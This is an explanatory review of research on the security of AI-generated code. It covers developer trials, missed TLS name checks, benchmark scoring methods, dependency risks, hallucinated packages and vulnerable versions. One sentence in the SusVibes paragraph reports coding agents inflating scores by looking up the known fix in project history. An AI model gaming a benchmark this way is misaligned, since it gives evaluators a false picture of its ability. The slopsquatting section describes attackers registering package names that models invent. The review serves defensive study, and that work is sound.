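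Later trials have mostly found no overall harm to security from AI assistance, but it has not eliminated flaws either. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 freelance and other developers to build part of a website with Flask, a Python framework. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked each working solution for five kinds of flaw. Average scores out of five were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, but the differences were not statistically significant.

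Gemini seemed to help with some flaws much more than others. About 40% of the solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. But over 90% in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. This may be because a programmer can protect a password with one call to a suitable library, whereas Flask has no built-in protection against forged requests, so the programmer has to know to add an extension or write the protection themselves.

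In the same trial, 90 of the 159 participants reported using official documentation and 84 reported using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The participants worked remotely, so the researchers couldn't see what they read or whether they checked the behaviour their code depended on.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although they had just discussed security, none mentioned it in their first prompt. Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile by editing a number. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

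Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who altered ChatGPT's answers to recommend insecure methods such as MD5, an outdated hash function. Developers frequently accepted these answers, though fewer did when given security guidelines. Both studies show that people can overlook flaws in an assistant's code. Neither shows how often this happens at work, since 14 people are too few and the altered answers were deliberately bad.

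Coding agents add a further problem because they also run commands on the machine. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 agent users about reviewing code and approving an agent's actions, such as changing a database or server configuration. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A reviewer may therefore read every line of a program without closely checking an agent's changes to the settings the program relies on. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative. But its results fit with *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions in which agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Such questions could reveal an assumption before it reaches the code.

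### A certificate with the wrong name

Researchers have observed one persistent mistake in both finished software and a controlled trial with an AI assistant. It concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between programs and servers. A server identifies itself with a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a name such as `bank.example`. The connecting program has to check that the authority is genuine and that the certificate names the intended server.

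Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to write a function that opens a TLS connection using JSSE, a library that comes with Java. The participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Half of them had GitHub Copilot, running the GPT-4o model, for this task. A simple answer might look like this:

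```java
SSLSocketFactory factory =
    (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
SSLSocket socket =
    (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket("bank.example", 443);
socket.startHandshake();
```

By default, JSSE checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate, but it compares the name in the certificate with the one the program requested only if the program enables that check. Without it, `startHandshake` can succeed even when the program is connected to a server other than `bank.example`. Programmers can easily assume otherwise, because the name appears in the code and Java's higher-level class for web connections does check it.

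An attacker who controls a café's wireless network could therefore obtain a genuine certificate for `evil.example`, intercept the connection and present that certificate. The authority is real, so the handshake succeeds, and the program sends its passwords to the attacker. To prevent this, the programmer has to add three lines before the handshake:

```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
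params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

None of the 44 solutions checked the name, with or without Copilot. All of them worked, because a test against the real server succeeds whether or not the program checks the name. Only four participants said afterwards that they had not solved the task securely. Participants with Copilot took 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for those without it.

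The researchers also counted a solution as insecure if it did not specify a recent version of TLS, and 37 of the 44 did not. This standard is strict because Java has disabled the two oldest versions of TLS by default since 2021, so leaving the version open is reasonable on an up-to-date runtime, though risky on an old one.

When Mousavi and colleagues reopened the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices", it added the missing name check in 42% of cases. In nearly half of the rest, it recommended a check but didn't write one. GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared, and newer models may well add the check unprompted. The finding that participants didn't notice the missing check is less likely to become outdated.

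In 2012, Martin Georgiev and colleagues found the same omission in finished software. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* examined programs other than web browsers and found broken certificate checks in payment software, a mobile banking app and several widely used libraries. The programmers of Amazon's PHP library for payments had tried to turn the name check on by setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, an option in the data transfer library cURL, to `true`. But the option took a number, and the safe value was 2, the default. PHP converted `true` to 1, which only checked that the certificate contained some name. The code would have been safe if the programmers had left the option alone.

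cURL's developers responded the same year by making the value 1 an error, and since 2019 cURL has treated it the same as 2. The line that once switched the check off now leaves it on.

### What survives a crash

Programmers have similar misunderstandings about operating systems, especially about when data reaches the disk. To replace a settings file safely, programs often write the new version to a temporary file and then rename it over the old one. Many programmers believe that after a power cut, either the complete old file or the complete new one will remain.

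The rename is all-or-nothing for other programs running at the time. But the POSIX standard, which describes how Unix-like systems should behave, does not guarantee that the new data will reach the disk before the new name does. If the power fails in between, the settings file can be empty. To avoid this, the program has to call `fsync`, which tells the system to write the data to disk, before renaming the file. The upload function doesn't use a temporary file and empties an existing picture as soon as it opens it, so a crash at that moment can destroy both the old and new versions.

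In 2014, Thanumalayan Pillai and colleagues published the first broad study of such assumptions, *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*. They recorded the file operations of eleven widely used systems, including databases and version-control programs, worked out what a crash at each point could leave on the disk, and checked whether the program could recover. They found 60 vulnerabilities. They also tested six Linux file systems, which differed widely in what they preserved after a crash, so a program that recovered from every crash on its author's machine could still lose data on a customer's.

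Even a program that calls `fsync` can lose data, because the call can fail. In 2020, Anthony Rebello and colleagues studied five well-known data stores, including PostgreSQL and SQLite, and found that none handled such failures adequately. After a failed `fsync`, Linux file systems marked the unsaved data as saved, so a second call could return success even though the data had never reached the disk.

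### Checks that the compiler removes

A programmer can also write a correct-looking safety check that never runs. Suppose a C program receives a length `len` from a user and wants to make sure that adding it to the address `buf` doesn't produce a number too large for the machine to store:

```c
if (buf + len < buf)
    return ERROR;
```

The programmer expects an oversized sum to wrap round to a small number, which would make the condition true. On many processors the addition does wrap. But the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined and lets the compiler assume that it never happens. If `len` can't be negative, the compiler can conclude that the condition is always false and delete the check without violating the standard. An attacker can then supply a huge length and the program won't reject it. A safe version compares `len` with the space remaining, so it never calculates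 the oversized sum.

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Xi Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that searches for code a compiler could delete only by assuming that the program never does anything undefined. The tool found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, in software that included the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database.

The problem remained ten years later, when Jianhao Xu and colleagues studied 4,827 bug reports for GCC and Clang, the two most popular C compilers, in *Silent Bugs Matter*. They concluded that it is unrealistic to expect programmers to understand and obey all of a compiler's assumptions. Compiler options can turn off some of these optimisations, and the Linux kernel uses several of these options. The same source code can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on the options used to compile it.

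### Careless programmers, bad interfaces and missing contracts

Some evidence supports blaming programmers for not reading the manual. Library documentation contained warnings about the libraries' weaknesses, but Perry and colleagues' participants apparently never read them. In the Flask trial, more experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer code. Brun and colleagues suggest that closer attention alone might overcome some blindspots.

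Carelessness can't explain the pattern of mistakes in the Java trial, however. In the same session, only three of the 44 participants replaced JSSE's check of the issuing authority with code that accepted any certificate, while all 44 omitted the check of the name. The obvious difference is that JSSE performs the first check by default. The researchers had made that default easy to use by registering their test server's certificate on every machine, whereas developers who test against an unregistered server have a reason to switch the check off. Even so, the comparison supports interface design as the main explanation. The history of cURL does too, because a change to the library made a common mistake harmless without retraining anybody.

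Georgiev and colleagues also mainly blamed the interfaces. JSSE's designers did have a reason for their choice, since TLS can carry many kinds of traffic and the rules for matching names depend on the kind. This is a good reason to let programs change the rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule by default.

The file-system cases are different because no document contained the information programmers needed. A careful programmer could read the whole POSIX standard without learning what a particular file system preserves after a crash, and an AI system trained on the same documents would be no better informed. The compiler cases fall in between. The C standard includes the rule, but a programmer has to know that it applies to a line of code that looks like ordinary arithmetic.

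Each cause needs a different remedy. Telling a programmer or an AI system to "write secure code" can help when they know a rule but have not applied it, as the follow-up prompts to Copilot did in some cases. A dangerous default is better fixed in the library, where one change protects every program that uses it. Where the contract is missing, someone has to find out what the system does, by cutting the power or simulating a power cut, and document it.

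## How benchmarks test the security of AI-written code

Testing whether code works doesn't reveal flaws like the missing name check in the Java trial, so researchers have built benchmarks that also score security. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, with a method for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models.

Reviewing thousands of programs by hand is impractical, so researchers automate the scoring. They run a static analyser over the code, attack the running program, check a formula with a mathematical solver, or use another language model to judge the code. Each method substitutes something different for the system on which the code will eventually run.

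### Static analysis and library models

The earliest benchmarks used static analysis, often with CodeQL, a tool from GitHub. To find path traversal, CodeQL traces the file name from the web request to `open`. Its library models list which functions bring in data from users, which pass it along, which make it safe, and which are dangerous for it to reach.

Without a description of the web framework that delivers an upload, the analyser can't identify `name` as untrusted input. If it has no description of `join`, it may lose track of `name` when the function builds the path. If either happens, it reports nothing, just as it would for safe code. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysers need explicit support for each web framework.

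Static analysers can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 test in which the developers of SecurityEval, a benchmark of 130 Python prompts, checked the same GitHub Copilot code with CodeQL and by hand. CodeQL found the weakness that the prompt was meant to provoke in 24 of the 130 samples (18.46%), and manual inspection found it in 96 (73.84%). Anyone relying on CodeQL alone would have thought that about four fifths of the code was free of the weakness, when only about a quarter was. CodeQL may have had no rule at all for the weaknesses in some of the 72 extra samples, so the gap can't be attributed to missing library models alone. Both products have also changed since the test.

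Some checks are much cruder than CodeQL. The scanner in Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Pass@k*, looks for seven risky Python patterns. One is calling `yaml.load`, which reads a settings file, without specifying a loader. This rule doesn't flag programs that specify the unsafe loader. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that AI-written Python programs often passed the unsafe loader to `yaml.load`, and every such program they inspected was insecure.

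Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct CodeQL's errors with language models in *RealSec-bench*. They started from 4,000 popular Java projects, used CodeQL to pick 532 with many apparent flaws, and extracted over 20,000 candidates. After checks by GPT-4.1 and human experts, 105 tasks from 30 projects remained. In each task, a model has to write a function from a description that doesn't hint at the confirmed flaw in the original version.

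The project's own unit tests check whether the new function works, and CodeQL then scans it. If CodeQL raises no alert, the function counts as secure. If it does, several language models assess the alert and another decides whether it is false. Of 89 alerts that people had reviewed, 44.9% were genuine. Filtering alerts with the language models raised that share to 81.7% and kept 98% of the genuine ones.

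The panel can correct CodeQL's false alarms but not its missed flaws, which never reach the panel. The 98% is the share of CodeQL's alerts that are genuine flaws, not the share of all flaws that CodeQL finds. The tasks were also chosen using CodeQL, so none is built around a flaw it can't recognise. More than half of them concern log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by including a line break in the input.

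### One BaxBench task from prompt to verdict

Running an attack avoids the need for library models, because the real library takes part in the test. BaxBench does this for backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 environments, each consisting of a language and a web framework, which gives 392 tasks in six languages. One scenario, ImageTransfer, is an upload service. A simpler one is Calculator, here with the Python framework FastAPI:

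1. The researchers give the model a specification of a server that receives an arithmetic expression at the address `/compute` and returns the result. The prompt also lists the exact package versions available.
2. The model writes the application, and the researchers start it in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and packages.
3. A functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and expects 5.
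4. A fixed list of attacks follows. In the paper's illustration, one attack sends `print(PWND)` in place of a sum, and it succeeds if the application runs this as code.
5. The application counts as correct and secure if it passes the functional tests and no attack succeeds.

A simple solution would give the expression to Python's `eval`, which runs any text as code. This solution would produce 5 in step 3 but fail in step 4. A solution that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs could pass both steps.

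Either verdict applies only to the versions in the container, one of FastAPI and one of Python.

Benchmarks sometimes cannot complete their security tests on an application. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) ran 28 BaxBench scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a set of security requirements from his own manual. With the requirements, 86% of the working applications withstood every attack, compared with 65% without them. But the security tests could not be completed for ten applications with the requirements, compared with five without them, because the stricter code refused input that the attacks needed.

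Stricter code also failed functional tests. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. A third used a hash library that the container lacked, and might have run on a server that had it. With the requirements, 18 of the 28 applications were both working and secure, compared with 17 without them, so the combined score barely reflected the clear gain among working programs.

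A framework can also block an attack that the model's code does not defend against. In *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on BaxBench and CWEval, a benchmark of single functions. They listed the defences that ought to stop each attack and had language models look for them in the working code. In 1,100 cases the code resisted the attack without an expected defence, and in 287 it had the defence but the attack succeeded anyway. On BaxBench, many of the cases without an expected defence were safe because of protections such as the framework's own cleaning of paths. Counting this code as secure is correct for the framework tested, but does not show that it would be safe under another.

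### What CWEval shows about library defaults

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea on a smaller scale, with 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that cover 31 entries in CWE, a public list of types of software weakness. The model receives a file with a function's name, a comment on what the function should do and the imports it may use, and fills in the rest. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness. Each task also has two working solutions approved by humans, one insecure and one secure, so the researchers can confirm that the tests tell them apart.

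The imports largely determine which library the function will use, which affects the score. Santos de Moura and colleagues pooled programs from 32 models and calculated the share of working programs that had each weakness. Among programs that check signed login tokens, the share was 73% in Go, 71% in C and 4% in Python. Such programs should accept only a particular signing algorithm. Python's library requires the programmer to name one before it will decode a token, so nearly every Python program did. The programs in C and Go verified the signature but accepted any algorithm of the same family.

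The ranking reversed for YAML settings files. 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they reused the unsafe loader that the prompt had imported, while none of the JavaScript programs were, because their loader is safe by default. Several weaknesses have only one or two tasks, so these percentages describe particular tasks and not the languages in general. Still, the same 32 models wrote all of these programs, so a CWEval score measures a model together with the libraries it was given.

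### What a solver proves

A solver can in principle examine every possible input, which no list of attacks can do. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave 500 prompts in security-sensitive areas to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and checked the 3,500 resulting programs with COBALT, their company's tool. It flagged 55.8% of them. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. By subject, it ranged from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

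COBALT first searches for suspicious patterns. It then turns some of them into formulas for Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. A common pattern in C is a request for enough memory to hold `n` whole numbers:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. An oversized product can wrap round to a small one, and the program then gets far less memory than it goes on to use. COBALT treats `n` as any 32-bit number and asks whether 4n can come out smaller than n. Z3 answers with a value such as n = 2³⁰ + 1, for which

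4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4,

and in 32-bit arithmetic that leaves 4. The program would receive room for a single number.

The arithmetic is correct, but on a typical 64-bit server C calculates this product with 64 bits. If `n` is an ordinary `int`, the result is 4,294,967,300 without wrapping, and the program requests about four gigabytes. The solver's proof is therefore about a simplified machine. Its formula also allows any value of `n`, although the code that calls the function may already have rejected large ones.

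In the study's smaller set of 250 programs, the solver had confirmed findings in 90, and CodeQL reported none of them. Blain and Noiseux see this as a structural weakness of CodeQL, whose rules for such overflows generally need a path from an attacker's input to the calculation. A function on its own often has no such path. The solver assumed that the caller could pass dangerous values, while CodeQL generally needed evidence of that in the code. Which approach is right depends on the program that uses the function.

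The solver confirmed only 1,055 findings, a little over half of the flagged programs, and the rest were pattern matches. The researchers chose seven findings to test on a real machine, and six of the attacks worked. The seventh targeted a program that unpacked an archive without checking the paths inside it. Python 3.12 raised an error and blocked the attack, but the researchers still considered the code vulnerable because the model had written no protection of its own.

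### A language model as judge

*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite rule, under which a program passes if the language's runtime prevents the attack. Each of its 307 tasks consists only of a description in ordinary language, so the model being tested has to choose its own libraries. An AI agent starts the program in a container and installs missing packages, but doesn't correct the program's code. After the tests, a language model, GPT-5 nano, decides whether each attack succeeded, based on the code, the output, a record of which statements ran, and a description of what the attack must not achieve.

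The record matters because output may not show what a program did. Two programs might both return nothing when someone requests a forbidden file, one because it rejected the path and the other because it tried to open the file and failed for an unrelated reason. A test that only compares output with an expected answer would give both the same mark.

One example closely resembles the upload function. A program relied on `os.path.join` to keep requests inside a folder, but the attack supplied an absolute path, which made `join` discard the folder. The record showed the program listing the contents of `/usr/bin`, and the judge marked the program insecure. A judge that only read the code might have made the same mistake about `join` as the programmer.

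For an unfamiliar library, a stronger model searches the web for documentation. This helps with gaps in the judge's training, but documentation describes what a library should do. If the library has a defect, the judge will probably repeat the documentation's error unless the defect shows up in that run. The judge may also be confidently wrong about a library and never look it up.

Patir and colleagues compared the judge with people on 307 test results, about half of them from security tests. People agreed with about 91% of the passes the judge gave. The judge did worst on a few cases of code and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a program or a database query. Stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the human labels about as often. When the researchers simulated how such errors would affect a ranking of ten models, the top model almost never changed.

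The scores are less stable. Using Opus 4.7, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code produced working and secure programs for 4.9% of the Python tasks in their experiment. In Farinha's baseline run with the same agent and model, the figure was 20.3%. Farinha used 59 tasks, a different judge and another version of the setup, so the difference has no single known cause. Neither number alone is a complete measure of the security of Claude Code's programs.

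### Secure-and-correct scores

Most of these benchmarks report the chance that one attempt gives code that both works and resists the attacks. To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, researchers save n attempts, count the b that are both working and secure, and calculate

1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts succeed. The score is 2% for one attempt but about 75% for 50, so a high score for many attempts is little comfort to a developer who accepts the first answer.

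Reporting security only for working programs can also mislead. In experiments for Patir and colleagues' 2026 review, asking GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and revise its code raised the secure share of its working CWEval programs from 71.3% to 95.8%. But the share of all programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 60.5% to 57.1%. In one task, the model switched to a better encryption mode whose output the test's code couldn't decrypt.

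| Benchmark | What the model writes | What decides security | Working and secure, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | A web backend (392 tasks) | Attacks in a container | Claude Opus 4.5: 56.1% |
| CWEval | One function (119 tasks) | An attack input for each task | Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 66% |
| DualGauge | A program from a description (307 tasks) | A language model that reads a record of the run | GPT-5.4 in Codex: 24.3% (Python) |
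| RealSec-bench | A function in a Java project (105 tasks) | CodeQL, with language models to review alerts | All five models tested: under 6% |

Farinha quotes BaxBench's published figure, which rises to 68.6% when the prompt names the weaknesses that the attacks will test.

The rows aren't comparable because much of the variation comes from the tasks and the rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 91.6% on CWEval with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, far higher than its score on DualGauge with the newer GPT-5.4. DualGauge's descriptions often don't specify the output format, and Patir and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 functional failures they examined were format errors, such as putting the right answer in the wrong structure. On RealSec-bench, the best model passed the unit tests in only 16% of tasks, so most of its failures were unrelated to security.

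Comparisons within one benchmark are much more informative than comparisons across benchmarks. The October 2026 study by Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families across three generations, covering models released up to August 2026. It collected 100 programs per task from each model, or 380,800 in total. None of the prompts mentioned security. In every family, the newest flagship wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the first flagship did.

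The share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest among the newest flagships. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code in 94% of attempts, compared with 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the share that worked but were insecure stayed roughly the same, at 28%. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash did equally well on working and secure code.

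Progress was uneven across types of flaw. Nearly all the working programs from nearly every model were open to log injection, although removing line breaks prevents it. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also introduced a weakness that their predecessors had mostly avoided. When asked to search a text, they treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a search pattern that can keep a server busy for a very long time if it is malicious. The older models had done a plain text search.

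Scores are lower when an agent has to work in an existing project. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports results from March 2026 on SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 such tasks. GPT-5.4 in Codex produced working code for 62.6% of them and secure code for 17.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor, another coding tool, reached 73.7% and 13.4%. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in low scores. It also added a check because some agents had scored too high by looking up the correct fix in the project's history.

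### The upload function on a different server

Suppose the server that will run the upload function has a faulty `normpath` that leaves double dots in place if the name contains a certain unusual character. The cleaned path might then begin with `/srv/uploads/` and still contain enough double dots to lead to `/etc/passwd`. The `startswith` check would accept this path, and the kernel would follow the dots out of the folder.

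CodeQL wouldn't detect this, because it never runs `normpath`. If its library model treats a normalized path as safe once the prefix has been checked, CodeQL reports no problem, whichever server the code runs on.

The function would also pass an exploit test run in a container with the correct version. Even with the faulty version, the usual attack, `../../etc/passwd`, would fail because it doesn't contain the unusual character. The researchers would need both the faulty version and an attack containing that character to detect the vulnerability.

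The solver's answer would depend on how the formula described `normpath`. If the formula stated that the function removes all double dots that lead out of the folder, the solver could prove that no name escapes. If the formula left `normpath` undescribed and let it return any text, the solver would find an escaping path and report a flaw, which would be correct for this server but a false alarm on every other.

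A judge like DualGauge's would most likely pass the function, because the record from the container would show nothing wrong and `normpath` is documented as resolving double dots. If the record came from the faulty server and the attack included the unusual character, the record could show the file being written in the wrong place, and the verdict would depend less on the documentation.

### Why benchmarks keep the environment fixed

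If a benchmark let its packages update from week to week, and one model scored higher in June than another had in March, nobody could tell whether the model or the packages had made the difference. With a fixed container, other researchers can repeat the test and compare models on equal terms. In Farinha's BaxBench baseline for Opus 4.5, which used one framework, 61% of the code was working and secure, close to the published 56.1%. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared their CWEval results for OpenAI's models with an earlier study's and found a similar decline in insecure working code, from 36% to 14% in the earlier study and from 30% to 13% in theirs.

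Those are good reasons to fix the environment when comparing models, but they don't support the claim that a given program is secure on a customer's machine, because the container replaces the software the customer would need to know about. A container also doesn't fix the whole environment. On Linux, it includes its own libraries but uses the host machine's kernel, so two laboratories with identical containers may be testing on different kernels.

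A fixed environment can also put some programs at a disadvantage. Patir and colleagues examined 120 C++ programs that had failed in DualGauge and found that 22 had failed only because the container lacked a library they used. Such failures had made the absolute scores too low, but leaving them out hardly changed the ranking.

BaxBench, CWEval, DualGauge and RealSec-bench don't report how their verdicts change with the operating system or library version, so the size of the effect is unknown, though it is clearly not zero. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Python programs for tasks that involve unpacking an archive typically called `extractall` without a filter. Python's tar library began applying its protective filter by default in Python 3.14. Such a program could therefore fail the security test on Python 3.13 and pass on 3.14 without any change to its code.

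To measure the effect, researchers could take the model-written programs they have already saved, run them in a second container with different versions of the same packages, and count how many verdicts change.

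## The packages and versions that AI systems choose

BaxBench's prompts list the exact package versions in the container. Outside a benchmark, an AI system often chooses the packages and sometimes the versions. Every package it imports adds code to the trusted computing base that neither the model nor the developer wrote.

### What one import adds

The upload function imports only `os`, which comes with Python. If the developer had asked for a JavaScript server, the answer might well have started by loading Express, a popular web framework:

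```js
const express = require("express");
```

Express relies on other packages, which rely on others in turn. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) counted 47 of these dependencies in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On Node.js, each package has the full rights of the program that loads it. Any of these packages could write outside `/srv/uploads` without using the upload function, so the policy now depends on all of them. A package can also run a script while npm is installing it, before the program starts.

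The program also depends on everyone who can publish a new version of those packages. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated, using data up to April 2018, that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's login to publish a version of the eslint-scope package that tried to send users' files to a remote server.

More recently, Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, found an average of 83.7 dependencies in 50 popular npm projects. This average can't be used to measure growth over time, because Arafat chose popular projects and included packages that only the projects' developers need. The average for 50 popular Python projects was 10.2, so an AI system's choice of language can matter as much as its choice of package.

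In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) examined 1,077,946 packages, about a quarter of those on npm in September 2023. About 61% had at least one dependency, and 21.6% had a known flaw somewhere in their dependency network. Many of those flaws may be harmless in practice because a program may never call the faulty function, but malicious code can do harm just by being installed.

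### Packages that do not exist

Code written by language models sometimes imports packages that nobody has published, an error known as package hallucination. While the package name is unregistered, this is only a nuisance, because the installation fails and the developer looks for another package. But anyone with an email address can register the name on npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

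An attacker can therefore ask models ordinary programming questions, collect the package names they invent and publish malware under those names, an attack called slopsquatting. When a model later suggests one of the names to a developer who tries to install it, the installation succeeds and the malware runs.

A coding agent that runs its own code would normally notice a missing package and could correct the mistake. Once an attacker has registered the package's name, the agent no longer gets that warning. The same test installs the malware, and it may even pass if the fake package provides the functions the code expects.

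*We Have a Package for You!*, by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, is the best-known study of how often models name packages that do not exist. The researchers gave 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 Python and JavaScript programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and collected 576,000 answers. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

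Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for this selection. The best result was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's in the earlier study. In both studies, the models answered from memory. The rates may be quite different for agents that can consult a registry or run the code.

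Invented packages can be miscounted because a Python package's name can differ from the name that programs import. For example, `import cv2` is correct although the package is called `opencv-python`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such imports as inventions, and correcting this and other errors lowered the rates by about a fifth.

Churilov also found that somebody registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Since 2% to 3% of answers contained an invented package, this suggests that roughly one answer in several thousand includes a package name that somebody will soon register. The estimate treats all names alike, but an attacker would prefer names that models repeat often. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach customers of several AI companies,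 although the registries block some of these names.

The models also suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had already published malware before the registries removed it.

### Versions with known flaws

A real package can still be unsafe if the model chooses an old version. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked for a version number beside each import. One answer specified version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, an encryption library, which installs without warning but has seven known flaws.

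Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of tasks involved at least one package version with a known flaw. The models could not look up versions or run their code, but newly discovered flaws explain only a small part of the result. For each model, at least 72% of the flaws were public before its training data ended. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the training data ended, probably because older releases appear in more tutorials and projects. Three quarters of the version numbers given for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0.

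The study's design made the percentages higher than they would be for ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and when a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026. The flawed version that appears most often in their results is Django 6.0.1. It came out after most of the models' training data ended, so Wang and colleagues probably filled in many of those entries themselves.

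Agents working on real projects chose flawed versions much less often. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined proposed changes to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The agents and people may have been doing different work, and the study doesn't report whether the agents could search a registry or run code. Its percentages are also per package, while those of Wang and colleagues are per task.

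The two studies also seem to differ on how easy these choices are to fix. Singla and colleagues found that a patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' flawed choices, and that most of the flawed choices needed only a minor upgrade. Wang and colleagues found a safe release in the same major version for only 63 of 1,289 flawed versions. But they counted a release as safe only if it had no known flaws at all, which is a much stricter test than whether it fixes a particular flaw.

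### Functions that are missing, outdated or misused

A model may also write code for one version of a library and specify another. Wang and colleagues installed the specified versions and ran a type checker, a tool that looks for inconsistencies such as calls to functions that don't exist. In 17 to 70 of the 1,000 tasks, depending on the model, the first problem the checker reported was a function or other feature that it could not find in the installed library. These reports are only a rough guide, because in a separate set of tasks, more than a third of the GPT-5.4 programs that the checker rejected passed their tests.

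The Python version mattered more. Many old packages need `distutils`, which Python 3.12 removed. With the packages and versions DeepSeek V3.2 chose, 91% of programs installed and passed the type checker on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12.

An agent that can run its code will usually notice a missing function or a failed installation. It may not notice code that works but is unsafe, such as the YAML loader that models often chose in CWEval or a TLS connection that never checks the server's name. A guide to instructing coding assistants from OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, quotes a warning from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, which attribute some insecure suggestions to outdated programs in the training data. Their example is models that still protect passwords with MD5, and a login page that does this passes every ordinary test.

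### Settings for the server

AI systems also write server configuration files. These settings determine which account the web server runs under, and therefore which files the kernel's permission check will protect if the upload function fails.

In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how 16 models write roles for Ansible, a tool that installs and configures software automatically. A role is a set of files that tells Ansible what to do. The researchers first asked each model for a role that installs Tomcat, a Java web server, without mentioning security. The models had no web search and did not run the roles they wrote.

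All 16 roles had security weaknesses. None used Ansible's encrypted storage for passwords, and six did not set file permissions. Only one scored above average on the researchers' security measure, in a collection that also included 119 roles written by people. Each model wrote only one role at this stage, so the ranking of individual models means little.

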